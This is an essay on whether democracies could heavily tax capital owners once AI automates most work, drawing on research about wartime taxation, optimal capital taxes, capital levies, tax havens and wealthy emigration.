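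The evidence that democracy reduces inequality is even weaker for wealth. In *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*, Scheve and Stasavage (2017) studied the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent in 11 countries between 1900 and 2010 and found no sign that competitive elections reduced it. In France, a workers' organiser promised in 1833 that under a republic the rich alone would pay taxes. France became a stable democracy after 1870, but the top 1 percent's share of wealth did not fall in the next two decades, and by 1910 it had risen to 60 percent.

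One reason may be that elections are often about issues other than taxes. Voters have to choose between parties that each take positions on many issues, so someone who would like to tax the rich may still vote for the party that defends her church. Scheve and Stasavage show that religious conflict had material consequences in Europe. Countries without a state religion, where people were more likely to fight over who should run the schools, introduced universal compulsory education about 30 years later on average than countries with one. A voter who loses her wages to AI should care more about taxes, but religion or immigration may still matter more to her.

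Democracies also redistribute in ways that don't single out the rich. *Government Redistribution and Development* (Fisher-Post and Gethin, 2023) estimates who pays taxes and who benefits from public spending in 151 countries. Transfers accounted for about 90 percent of the differences between countries in how much they reduce inequality, and taxes for only 10 percent. A government can tax nearly everyone at similar rates and still help the poor a great deal through its spending.

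Under full automation, owners would pay for most of this ordinary kind of welfare state even if voters' preferences stayed the same. If owners receive 80 percent of national income, they pay 80 percent of a flat income tax. The government would have to tax capital income at the same rate as wages, which many governments don't do now, but it wouldn't need rates that look confiscatory. This outcome seems more likely than a popular campaign to strip the rich of their fortunes.

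### Do governments have to keep investors content?

The idea that economic need protects the rich predates the debate about AI. Political scientists call it structural dependence, the thesis that any government must keep investors content because jobs and revenue depend on their investment.

Charles Lindblom gave a well-known version of this argument in 1982, when he compared the market to a prison. Suppose a government announces a new tax on profits. Some firms decide that a planned factory is no longer worth building, the people they would have hired stay unemployed, and voters blame the government. This can happen without firms conspiring or lobbying, because each is only protecting its own profits.

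The sociologist Fred Block argued in 1977 that officials protect business confidence because their revenue and popular support depend on it, even if they don't like capitalists or take orders from them. He allowed for exceptions in wars, depressions and periods of reconstruction, when business confidence matters less and officials can push through reforms that investors would otherwise stop.

*Social Democracy and the Class Struggle (2025)* distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, a capitalist economy can't run for long with profits at or below zero. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is compatible with very different divisions of income. In the strong version, the economy can sustain only one division of income, and any government that tries to give workers more will cause an investment strike and a slump, and then be defeated. Only the strong version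 could explain why democracies tax owners so much less than they might.

Wallerstein and Adam Przeworski showed that workers can have good reasons to limit their demands. In one of their models, a single union representing all workers chooses labour's share of output, and firms then decide how much to invest. If the union takes too much, firms invest less and wages suffer later, so a patient union leaves firms a good part of the profit. This holds, in the words of Frieden and Przeworski's volume, "unless workers can expropriate capital and run firms on their own".

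A capable AI system could give workers that ability, but they would still have to discipline themselves to leave some of the profits invested.

#### Taxing what owners spend

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) also tested the thesis directly in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false for taxes already in place. With suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

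A government can avoid discouraging investment by taxing only what owners spend. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can reinvest it at 10 percent. Without a tax, she can spend $100 now or $110 next year. If the government takes half of whatever she spends, she can buy $50 of goods now or $55 next year. Waiting still gets her 10 percent more, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

The result changes when owners see a tax coming. If an owner pays no tax this year but expects to lose half of her spending to tax next year, she can spend $100 now or $55 later, so she has a strong reason to spend the money at once. Even a 50 percent chance of the tax is enough, because it lowers the average amount she can spend next year from $110 to $82.50. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that policies that wouldn't reduce investment once in force do reduce it while people are waiting for them.

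This is a serious problem for democracies, since parties usually campaign on a tax before they pass it. Investment may fall as soon as the party rises in the polls. By the time it takes office, the economy may be in a slump that opponents can blame on the tax, and the government may drop the plan before anyone finds out that it would have been harmless. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, similarly concluded that capital's ability to move between countries tightened the limits on taxation only when investors expected taxes to rise.

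Making the rich economically dispensable helps only partly, because even if AI systems found and run firms, owners can still spend their money early instead of investing it. A government could replace the lost investment with a public fund ready to buy machines when private owners stopped. High returns would also help. If capital earned 100 percent a year, an owner who expected to lose half of her spending next year could spend $100 now or half of $200 then, so she would gain nothing by spending early.

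Trammell and Patel point out that the tax that discourages investment least is a poor way to reduce owners' power, because it leaves them their machines.

The direct evidence that owners' leverage keeps taxes low is weak. If their leverage did keep taxes low, governments that stopped money from leaving the country should have been able to tax the rich more, but Scheve and Stasavage found that countries with capital controls were no more likely to maintain high top rates of income or inheritance tax. This test isn't decisive, because an owner who can't move money abroad can still decline to build a factory at home. A better reason for doubt is that several countries that depended heavily on private investors started taxing them at rates above 70 percent in the twentieth century.

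### War and the top tax rate

Before 1914, no country taxed high incomes at more than 10 percent, and inheritance taxes never exceeded 15 percent, Scheve told Stanford News in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. He said top income tax rates rose above 70 percent in some of the countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, and above 90 percent in some countries during the Second. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, the top rate in advanced economies that mobilised for the first war rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. France's top rate rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919, Michigan Radio reports.

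Mass war explains when democracies raised taxes on the rich better than the extension of the vote does. Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, which uses data on inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, found little evidence that extending the suffrage raised these taxes and very strong evidence that mobilising for mass war did. Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), reached a similar conclusion about income taxes. She looked at wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served, and found that the tax increases lasted after peace returned.

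Scheve and Stasavage think the main cause of heavy wartime taxes on the rich was an argument about fairness. If the state conscripts young men to fight, it should conscript the wealth of people who are too old or too well connected to go. They call this a compensatory argument, because the tax makes up for a privilege the state has given the rich. Block's exception for wartime would also predict bolder taxation. Governments at war also need money, but Scheve says in the interview that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

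Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of fairness and debt, because the countries that conscripted the most men also tended to borrow heavily. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing towns within Britain. After the First World War, all British voters shared the same national debt, but some towns had lost many more men than others.

Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the fatality rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. In elections between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each additional percentage point of conscripts who died. Members of Parliament from places with heavy losses were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes. The effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed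 such taxes, so support for these taxes did not rise only because Labour won more seats.

This is good evidence that sacrifice changed the politics of taxation, though Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money probably mattered too. Sacrifice doesn't always lead voters to support taxing the rich. Tchaouchev cites research finding that places in Germany with more war dead gave more support to the extreme right. People who lose their jobs to AI may be as angry as bereaved families were and still vote for something other than a tax on capital.

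#### What would count as fair?

Scheve and Stasavage find that other arguments for taxing the rich have worked less well. The simplest is ability to pay, which holds that people with more money can better afford a higher rate. If this argument persuaded voters, taxes on large inheritances should have risen as the rich got richer, but in the 11 countries studied they didn't. Many people instead believe that everyone should pay the same rate, just as everyone has one vote. In surveys by Scheve and Stasavage, only a minority of Americans supported a tax schedule radically more progressive than the existing one.

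Given these findings, Trammell and Patel seem optimistic in expecting the public's dislike of inherited wealth to make redistribution easier. Heirs in 1900 had done no more to deserve their wealth than heirs in 2100 will have, yet democracies with broad suffrage taxed inheritances lightly until they had to raise mass armies. Owners whose AI does everything may look much like heirs, but voters tolerated heirs for generations and might tolerate these owners too.

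Automation would also remove the best argument voters have had for taxing the rich, that they should pay more when others are conscripted to fight. Scheve doesn't expect the post-war top tax rates to return, because countries now fight with drones and professional soldiers. AI would take this further, since a government that sent robots to war would not need to conscript anyone.

A compensatory argument doesn't have to be about war. Tchaouchev mentions recent survey experiments in which people became more supportive of progressive taxes after reading about government policies that had benefited the wealthy. Owners of AI could be vulnerable to the same argument. Their companies trained models on what millions of people had written, and some rely on public research, government contracts or export controls that hold back foreign competitors. If the state also rescued a large AI company during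 a crash, its owners would find it hard to argue that they had earned everything themselves. These advantages seem a more promising basis for heavy taxes than the size of the owners' fortunes, but nobody knows whether an argument based on them could ever be as persuasive as one made during a world war.

### Money and political influence

The remaining explanation is that the rich get what they want from government because they can pay for it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the most famous evidence for this in 2014. They checked which of 1,779 policy proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 were adopted by the government. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's opinions had almost no independent effect.

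Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group is getting its way. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich won 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent, an advantage much too small to count as rule by the wealthy.

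Both sides also studied affluent people at the 90th percentile of income, most of whom are well-paid professionals rather than major capital owners. We can't determine from their data how much influence billionaires have, or whether billionaires win more often on the taxes they care about most.

Scheve and Stasavage object more broadly that researchers often see an unequal democracy and conclude that the rich must have captured it, which makes the theory nearly impossible to disprove. According to one estimate, the richest 0.1 percent of American households held about 10 percent of wealth in the 1950s and 22 percent in 2012. Both shares are very large, yet top tax rates were far higher in the 1950s. Countries where it is much harder to buy political influence have also often failed to tax wealth heavily. So the political influence of the rich may explain less of past tax policy than people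 tend to assume.

Political spending by the rich could matter more in an automated economy. Suppose national income is 100 and owners receive 30 of it. A tax increase of 20 percentage points costs them 6, so they would rationally spend up to 6 to prevent it. If automation raises their income to 80, the same increase costs them 16. The shift in income that makes a majority want higher taxes also gives owners more reason to fight them and more money to spend on the fight.

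Some historical evidence supports this worry. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in new democracies, where an elite that loses its formal power may spend more on lobbying, control of the local police or influence within political parties, and end up controlling policy much as before.

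Owners who had become dispensable would have a similar motive. Structural dependence protects them for free, because politicians worry about investment without being asked. If that dependence ended, owners would have to pay for protection, and they could afford to pay a great deal.

Owners would also lose their most respectable argument, that a tax will destroy jobs, which isn't very convincing in a country where AI does all the work. But real voters have to guess what a tax will cost, while the voters in Meltzer and Richard's model know exactly. In the example with m at 0.7, voters would choose a 60 percent tax if they knew that k had fallen to 0.5, but only 30 percent if owners could persuade them that it was still 1. A campaign to keep people worried about growth might cost owners far less than the tax, and it could succeed for years after the worry had stopped being justified.

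If the rich controlled tax policy outright, the efficiency cost of taxation would be irrelevant. Meltzer and Richard allow for the tax to be set by someone other than a median voter, such as a dictator or a member of a junta. If that person's income is above the mean, m is greater than 1 and the preferred tax is zero, however small k is. This assumes that the government shares the revenue equally, and a ruler who could keep it would choose differently. Making owners dispensable would therefore not raise taxes in a country where the owners set them, because its effect is to lower k.

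## What would heavy taxation cost in an automated economy?

The argument for heavy taxation depends on the efficiency cost falling once AI does the owners' work. Part of that cost should fall, because society would no longer have to reward hard work and enterprise. Trammell and Patel also mention a smaller gain in a footnote. Today, taxing capital more than wages pushes people to invest too much in education and too little in equipment, and this distortion would disappear when the jobs do.

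But they still expect taxes on capital to be "much more inefficient than today", because of what these taxes do to saving.

### When growth depends on saving

In a rich country today, growth comes mostly from better technology. If a tax makes people save less, the country ends up with fewer machines per worker and an income perhaps 10 percent lower, but then grows about as fast as before.

Full automation could lead to capital-driven growth, in which machines build more machines and no shortage of workers slows them down. In the simplest version, growth depends on two numbers:

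growth rate = return on capital × share of income saved

In an automated economy, a tax that reduces saving lowers growth in every future year. The economist Tom Holden, quoted in Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Taxation in a strong AI world*, concludes that capital taxes will, if anything, become less desirable as labour's share of income falls.

Suppose an economy's capital earns 30 percent a year and its owners save 80 percent of that income. The economy grows by 24 percent a year and is about 74 times as large after 20 years. Suppose instead that the government takes half of the owners' income and gives it to people who spend all of it, while the owners still save 80 percent of what they have left. Growth falls to 12 percent a year, and after 20 years the economy is only about 10 times as large.

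If the government instead reinvests 80 percent of what it receives, including the profits on the machines it buys, growth stays at 24 percent. The loss in the first case therefore comes from the drop in saving, not from the owners' absence.

| Policy | Growth per year | Capital after 20 years | Public's spending money at the start | Public's spending money after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 24% | 7,390 | 0 | 0 |
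| 50% tax, all spent | 12% | 960 | 15 | 145 |
| 50% tax, 80% reinvested | 24% | 7,390 | 3 | 414 |

The owners are equally rich under both taxes, since their own capital grows by 12 percent a year either way. Reinvestment gives the public a fifth as much money at first, but they catch up after about 11 years and have nearly three times as much after 20. A government would have to win two or three elections before the plan paid off. By the end, the state would also own 87 percent of all capital, so the plan amounts to slow nationalisation.

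### The old case for not taxing capital at all

A well-known argument against taxing capital dates from the mid-1980s, when the economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley independently concluded that the best tax on capital in the long run is zero.

Compound interest explains some of the appeal of this result. Money that earns 10 percent a year grows to about 17 times the original sum in 30 years, but to only about 4 times if the interest is taxed at 50 percent. The tax therefore penalises people more heavily the longer they save, taking about 5 percent of what they could have spent after one year and 75 percent after 30.

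Judd's version was more surprising because it seemed to hold even for a government that cared only about workers. In his model, workers spend all their wages and capitalists live on their investments. Capitalists keep investing only if the return after tax compensates them for waiting. If the government taxes them, they let the capital stock shrink until after-tax returns recover. Workers then have fewer machines and earn lower wages, and they eventually lose more than the tax brings in.

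Straub and Werning (2020) re-examined the same two models in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* and showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Judd had assumed that the economy settles into a steady state in which everyone's consumption is positive, but it may never do so under the best policy for workers.

The outcome depends on how capitalists react to the prospect of higher taxes. They may save more now because they expect to be poorer later, or save less because saving has become less rewarding. Straub and Werning say that economists widely consider the first reaction more plausible. If capitalists do save more, a government that cares only about workers should keep raising the tax, because expecting the increases leads capitalists to build up more capital in the meantime. In one of their simulations, this takes about 200 years and ends with an annual tax of 85 percent on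 wealth.

If the second reaction is stronger, the best tax does fall to zero, but it can take centuries to get below 1 percent. If the two reactions cancel out, the best policy is a permanent wealth tax equal to the rate at which people discount the future. If people value consumption next year at 95 percent of consumption today, the tax is 5 percent a year.

In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) calls the assumption behind the high rates as plausible as Judd's. The optimal rate in this theory can be either zero or 85 percent, depending on how willing the rich are to wait, so the theory is weak evidence for any particular tax in an automated economy. But it removes a standard reason for thinking economics has already ruled out heavy taxes on capital.

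It also qualifies Przeworski and Wallerstein's warning that owners will spend their money early if they expect a tax. Some will, but others may save more to protect their future income.

Straub and Werning also cite a model by Marco Bassetto and Jess Benhabib that is more relevant to what a democracy would do. In that model, voters start with different amounts of wealth, and the median voter decides the tax. When output depends on capital alone, as it would under full automation, the median voter may want to tax capital forever.

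### Who would end up paying?

Albrecht objects to Trammell and Patel with an argument much like Judd's. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. With a 50 percent tax, a project has to earn 8 percent before anyone will fund it, so projects that would have earned between 4 and 8 percent go unbuilt. Machines become scarcer, so the remaining ones earn more, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. The owners still get their 4 percent, so workers bear the tax through lower wages.

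He thinks AI would make this worse. Firms that can easily swap workers for machines will also cut back sharply on machines when a tax makes them more expensive. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve the problem, because owners can always escape it by spending their money instead of investing it.

Albrecht's argument is convincing while most people still live on wages. It weakens as full automation approaches, because owners can pass the tax on only if pre-tax returns rise when machines become scarcer. In the growth example, a machine earns 30 percent no matter how many others there are, so a 50 percent tax cuts the owner's return to 15 percent, and there are no wages that could fall in response. An owner who would accept 4 percent still has good reason to invest, although the tax does slow growth.

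Heavy taxation would leave some business decisions unchanged. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a proportional tax on profits doesn't affect how much a firm automates. If replacing a department with AI makes the most profit before a 40 percent tax, it also makes the most profit after it. This is a drawback for the paper's purpose, which is to discourage firms from automating too much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to saving, because an owner can respond to a lower return by spending her money instead.

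Leaving taxes as they are would also have a cost. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet government deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of output, because income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital while demand for public services grows with the economy. If governments held services fixed in real terms, deficits would instead shrink by 1.5 percent of output. So even governments with no interest in redistribution may look for more revenue from capital well before full automation.

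### Taxing spending first and capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend that governments rely on consumption taxes as long as people remain the main consumers. They show that a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. For example, a 100 percent consumption tax doubles every price, which halves what existing wealth can buy. A constant consumption tax gives owners no reason to save less, like Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on what owners spend.

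Without wages, a consumption tax falls only on existing wealth. In theory, a government could then bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked, without slowing growth, by raising the tax high enough and dividing the revenue equally. At a rate of 900 percent, an owner's wealth would buy a tenth as much as it would without the tax.

A 900 percent consumption tax is unlikely to work, because owners would buy on the black market or have their companies buy yachts as business equipment. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see a supporting role for taxes on the return to capital once the consumption tax is as high as is practical.

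A consumption tax also has a small base when the rich are thrifty. In the growth example, owners start with an income of 30 and spend only 6, of which a 100 percent consumption tax takes 3. Growth stays at 24 percent, and after 20 years the public receives about 222 a year, compared with 145 from the income tax whose revenue was all spent. But at the start, no consumption tax could raise more than 6. Owners who cared mainly about getting richer could live modestly, pay almost no tax, and own more of the economy each year.

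Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is the extreme case of this problem. They imagine an AI system that owns all capital and buys nothing the government can tax as human consumption. The same mathematics applies if the owners are a few people who already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Everyone else lives entirely on revenue from a tax on that capital. Too low a tax would leave them poor despite the enormous wealth around them, but too high a tax would leave less to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

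In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent a year. Straub and Werning's permanent wealth tax follows the same formula. The rate doesn't depend on how productive the machines are or on the AI system's goals.

A 4 percent tax can take most of a year's income when returns are low, because it applies to the capital itself as well as to that income. With a return of 5 percent, capital of 100 becomes 105 by the end of the year, and the tax takes 4.2, or 84 percent of the income. With a return of 30 percent, it takes 5.2 out of 130, or about 17 percent of the income, and the capital still grows by nearly 25 percent.

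The result is sensitive to the assumption that the desire to share in future growth exactly balances the desire to enjoy some of it now. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood use what they consider a more realistic assumption, under which people who expect to be far richer later want more of the money today. The best rate is then about 11 percent if capital earns 20 percent, and about 14 percent if it earns 30 percent. In the second case, the tax takes 61 percent of the year's income and leaves growth at about 12 percent.

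A 50 percent tax produced this 12 percent growth rate in the earlier example when the public spent all the revenue. A sensible public might choose that outcome. Its income would still double about every six years, and people who have lost their wages need money now more than they will when they are much richer. Comparing a 74-fold increase with a 10-fold one therefore exaggerates how much the tax would hurt the people who voted for it.

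#### Which goods, and which machines?

A consumption tax could target AI services. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually bill their customers. It would apply only to final consumers, since charging businesses would discourage them from using AI in production. Governments could collect it wherever people use AI models, including in countries with no AI companies.

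Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a tax on AI services to become irrelevant. AI software can be copied to any suitable chip, so under full automation chips and robots are scarce and their owners receive almost all income. They conclude that only taxing this physical capital or spreading its ownership more widely would keep reducing inequality. They deliberately leave open how owners would change their saving in response, so their analysis is of little help in judging how much such taxes would slow growth.

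Cowen doubts that capital will come close to replacing labour any time soon, and that owners would keep most of the gains. He imagines a villain who can produce the whole world's output from a single watt of energy. The villain makes no profit if he hoards the output, so he has to lower prices until other people can afford to buy. This is a good reason to expect cheap goods but a weaker reason to expect equality, because the villain could sell mainly to other owners.

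Cowen would tax good homes in good locations, luxuries such as paintings and yachts, and health care, rather than capital in general. The first two taxes suit Korinek and Lockwood's first stage well. Korinek and Lockwood also think that taxing different goods at different rates would become more useful once labour matters less. Almost everyone gets old and ill, so a tax on health care might balance the budget, but it wouldn't do much to shrink the largest fortunes.

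### Land and other things nobody can make more of

If a government taxes robots, people build fewer robots. If it taxes land, there is as much land as before, and no owner can ship it abroad. The same goes for other resources in fixed supply. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that in an AI economy these might include radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can recreate. (Even here a heavy tax could do some damage, since high prices encourage people to look for new deposits.)

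However, taxes on natural resources can't raise very much. If a field earns $1,000 a year in rent, nobody will want to own it once the annual tax exceeds $1,000. Total revenue from these taxes therefore can't exceed the income that natural resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at roughly 5 percent of world income. American governments collect about 25 percent of national income in taxes, so even a 100 percent tax on resource income would replace only about a fifth of their revenue.

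Urban land would raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot, but it is valuable mostly because people want to be near other people, and a robot factory would gain less from being in a city. In the very long run, the ceiling could rise towards 100 percent if solar panels and factories cover the planet and land becomes the main thing in short supply. Land would then be a nearly ideal thing to tax. Trammell and Patel think this may be a long way off.

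Monopoly profits are similarly attractive to tax, because an owner who earns far more than she needed to justify an investment would still have made it after a heavy tax. AI could produce very large monopoly profits, but they are hard to distinguish from the returns on a reasonable risk that paid off. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion trying to build the same product, nine of them get nothing, and the tenth earns $110 billion. The winner's $100 billion profit looks far larger than it needed to be, but the ten companies together earned only 10 percent on their money. If a government took 90 percent of the winner's profit, few investors would fund the next attempt.

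If the government can't separate capital income that affects people's decisions from capital income that doesn't, Korinek and Lockwood's model still supports a somewhat higher tax on capital in general, because part of the tax falls on the second kind.

### Wealth taxes and lazy money

A wealth tax and a capital income tax can raise the same revenue but have different effects on who invests. *Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that some people persistently earn higher returns than others.

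Suppose two owners have $1 million each. One has a business that earns $200,000 a year, and the other has an investment that earns $20,000. A 40 percent tax on capital income takes $80,000 from the first and $8,000 from the second. A wealth tax of 4.4 percent raises the same total but takes $44,000 from each. The first owner has more left to reinvest under the wealth tax than under the income tax. The second owes more than she earns, so her wealth will shrink unless she finds a better use for it.

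In *Taxing Wealth and Capital Income When Returns are Heterogeneous* (2023), Guvenen and colleagues say their earlier work found large gains in efficiency and welfare from replacing capital income taxes with a wealth tax. In the 2019 version of *Use It or Lose It*, they found that the best tax on capital income was a large subsidy, which increased inequality in consumption. The best wealth tax slightly reduced that inequality.

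AI might remove the reason for preferring a wealth tax to a tax on capital income. If everyone had equally good AI advisers and earned the same return, the two taxes would be equivalent. The case for a wealth tax would also weaken if returns differed only because large investors could get better deals. Compared with a capital income tax, a wealth tax would then lower the tax bills of people with better access without rewarding skill. A wealth tax makes most sense while people still choose investments and some are clearly better at it.

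### A tax that happens only once

A capital levy seems to avoid the cost to growth because it taxes wealth that has already been invested. If the government took half of every fortune overnight, the factories would still be there. Korinek and Lockwood accept that in theory an unexpected levy is better than a continuing tax on the return to capital. They don't recommend one because it looks like expropriation and because owners would expect another.

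The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this second problem in 1977. A policy that is best when the government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples was patents. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly. Once it exists, everyone else would be better off if the government broke the promise and let them copy it.

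A levy creates the same temptation. A government may sincerely promise never to repeat it, but by the next year owners will have built more machines, and a second levy will look as costless as the first. If owners think there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing half their wealth, they expect to lose 5 percent a year on average. That would wipe out a 5 percent return, but it would only reduce a 30 percent return to 23.5 percent.

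Consumption taxes have the same problem, because, as Korinek and Lockwood concede, an unexpected increase in the rate is a levy on existing wealth.

Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian who surveyed capital levies in 1989, argued that in principle they need not discourage saving. If a government imposes one only after a rare disaster that it didn't cause and couldn't have faked, such as a world war, owners have no reason to expect another in normal times. Full automation might also qualify, since it should happen only once. But unlike the end of a war, it will have no clear date, so a government short of money could claim it had arrived whenever it liked.

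In practice most levies went badly. After the First World War, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Germany tried them to deal with their debts. Parliaments spent months or years arguing over the details, which gave owners time to hide their money or send it abroad. Germany's levy of 1919 had a top rate of 65 percent, but owners could pay in instalments, and within a few years inflation had made the instalments nearly worthless. In Britain the Labour Party campaigned for a levy but never got one.

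Eichengreen's main example of a successful levy was Japan's in 1946, with rates that rose from 25 percent to 90 percent on the largest fortunes. The government imposed it under American occupation, when wealthy Japanese had little power to block or delay the law. That makes it an awkward precedent for the argument that AI would let a democratic majority tax the rich.

West Germany passed a large levy democratically in 1952. The law took half of people's net wealth above an exemption and used the money to help refugees and those who had lost their homes or savings in the war. The argument for it was compensatory, of the kind Scheve and Stasavage describe, since owners whose houses were still standing had mostly just been lucky. Each person's tax bill was based on what they had owned in June 1948. Nothing they saved or built afterwards could increase it, so the levy gave them no reason to stop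 investing.

Owners could spread their payments until 1979. Leaving interest aside, paying half a fortune over 30 years takes about 1.7 percent of its original value each year. If the fortune grew by 6 percent a year, the final year's payment was about 0.3 percent of its value by then. In an economy growing by 24 percent a year, the annual payment would fall to that share of the fortune in about eight years. A government that wanted half of the owners' wealth would therefore have to take half of their shares at the start.

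## Could owners move their capital out of reach?

A government can take half of the owners' shares only if the owners or the shares are within its reach. To escape, owners can emigrate, build their next factory abroad, or record their profits somewhere with lower taxes.

These escapes avoid different taxes. Norway's wealth tax covers what residents own abroad as well as at home, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025). A Norwegian who builds a data centre in Ireland therefore owes as much wealth tax as before, but she avoids Norwegian corporation tax on the data centre's profits. If she moves to Switzerland and leaves her company behind, she stops owing wealth tax, but the company still pays corporation tax. Her company could also move profit on paper by selling its software to an Irish subsidiary and paying a fee to use it, which turns Norwegian profit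 into Irish profit.

### Moving the investment

Trammell and Patel think capital's mobility is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income less than wages. Investors care much more about where they live than where their machines are. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital even more mobile, partly because owners could relocate it faster.

An owner rarely ships a factory abroad. She stops investing in it and builds the next one elsewhere. Suppose she has $100 million of capital in each of two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes about eight years before she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If capital earns 100 percent, she has $200 million to invest in the first year alone, and by the end of it she has three times as much in the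 low-tax country. (Trammell and Patel, who make this comparison, speak more roughly of doubling in a decade and in a year.)

Machines may also lose their value faster. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, depreciate at 30 percent a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. At 30 percent, an owner who stopped replacing her chips would have withdrawn about half of their value from the country in two years.

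Factories today also need workers nearby, often skilled ones, but a robot factory could operate in an empty desert. Trammell and Patel add that new technology may let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Moving data centres out to sea or into orbit would make it hard to escape the law entirely. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. Owners could still register in a country that demands little of them, as shipowners have done for decades. Such countries would then be serving as tax havens, and governments have some experience of putting pressure on those.

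In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they failed to report their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel point out that such threats work because, as long as production needs people, a haven's real economy stays small however much money it attracts. Full automation would remove that limit. They fear that the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too strong, economically or militarily, for other countries to sanction.

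How quickly this could happen depends on how much investment moves. Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, and capital grows by 24 percent a year. If all new investment goes to the haven, it will hold half of the world's capital in a little over three years. If no investment moves, and the haven grows by 24 percent a year while taxes hold growth elsewhere to 12 percent, it will take about 45 years to reach half.

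The three-year case is far-fetched for a small country. Its neighbours would have to sell it the machines, and owners would have to trust a tiny government with half the world's wealth, even though it would be as tempted as any other to impose a capital levy. The fear is more realistic if the haven is already a large country.

### What holds AI capital in place

AI capital is much less mobile today than a robot factory would be. A large data centre can use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, and its developers need land, permits and a grid connection before it can operate. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil, not the local workforce. This supports their claim that AI capital doesn't have to be near workers, but it does have to be near a source of energy.

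Capital also has to go where advanced chips are available. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and American export rules restrict where the chips can be sent. A tax haven that antagonised the US government might have plenty of power but be unable to get the chips. Its data centres would also be worth attacking, and few small countries can defend them without a powerful ally.

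Finally, AI companies need customers. A government can tax what its residents buy, no matter where the computing happens, as the token tax described earlier would.

When capital is tied to a place, the government there can tax its owners more easily. Suppose a data centre earns 30 percent a year in the United States and would earn 25 percent, untaxed, in the next-best country. Its owner will accept an American tax of up to a sixth of the income before building abroad instead. Such a tax would raise useful revenue, but it is much lower than the heavy taxation a majority might want.

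The ties that keep capital in place may also loosen. If machines could build power stations and chip factories anywhere, owners would no longer depend on particular grids and suppliers. Customers would also matter less if human consumption became a shrinking part of the economy, as Korinek and Lockwood imagine. Governments therefore have more leverage over owners now than they are likely to have under full automation.

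### How many rich people leave?

A tax on residents' worldwide wealth doesn't depend on where the machines are, so owners can escape it only by leaving, hiding their assets or giving them away. The best evidence on leaving comes from Sweden and Denmark, where *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2026) used registers of what people owned and when they moved.

Sweden taxed household wealth above a threshold at 1.5 percent until a centre-right coalition unexpectedly won the 2006 election and abolished the tax within months. Before the repeal, about 0.2 percent of the wealthiest tenth emigrated each year, compared with 0.65 percent of the poorer half. After the repeal, emigration among people who had paid the tax fell by 30 percent relative to slightly less wealthy people. Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that raising the top rate by one percentage point would eventually reduce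 the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent.

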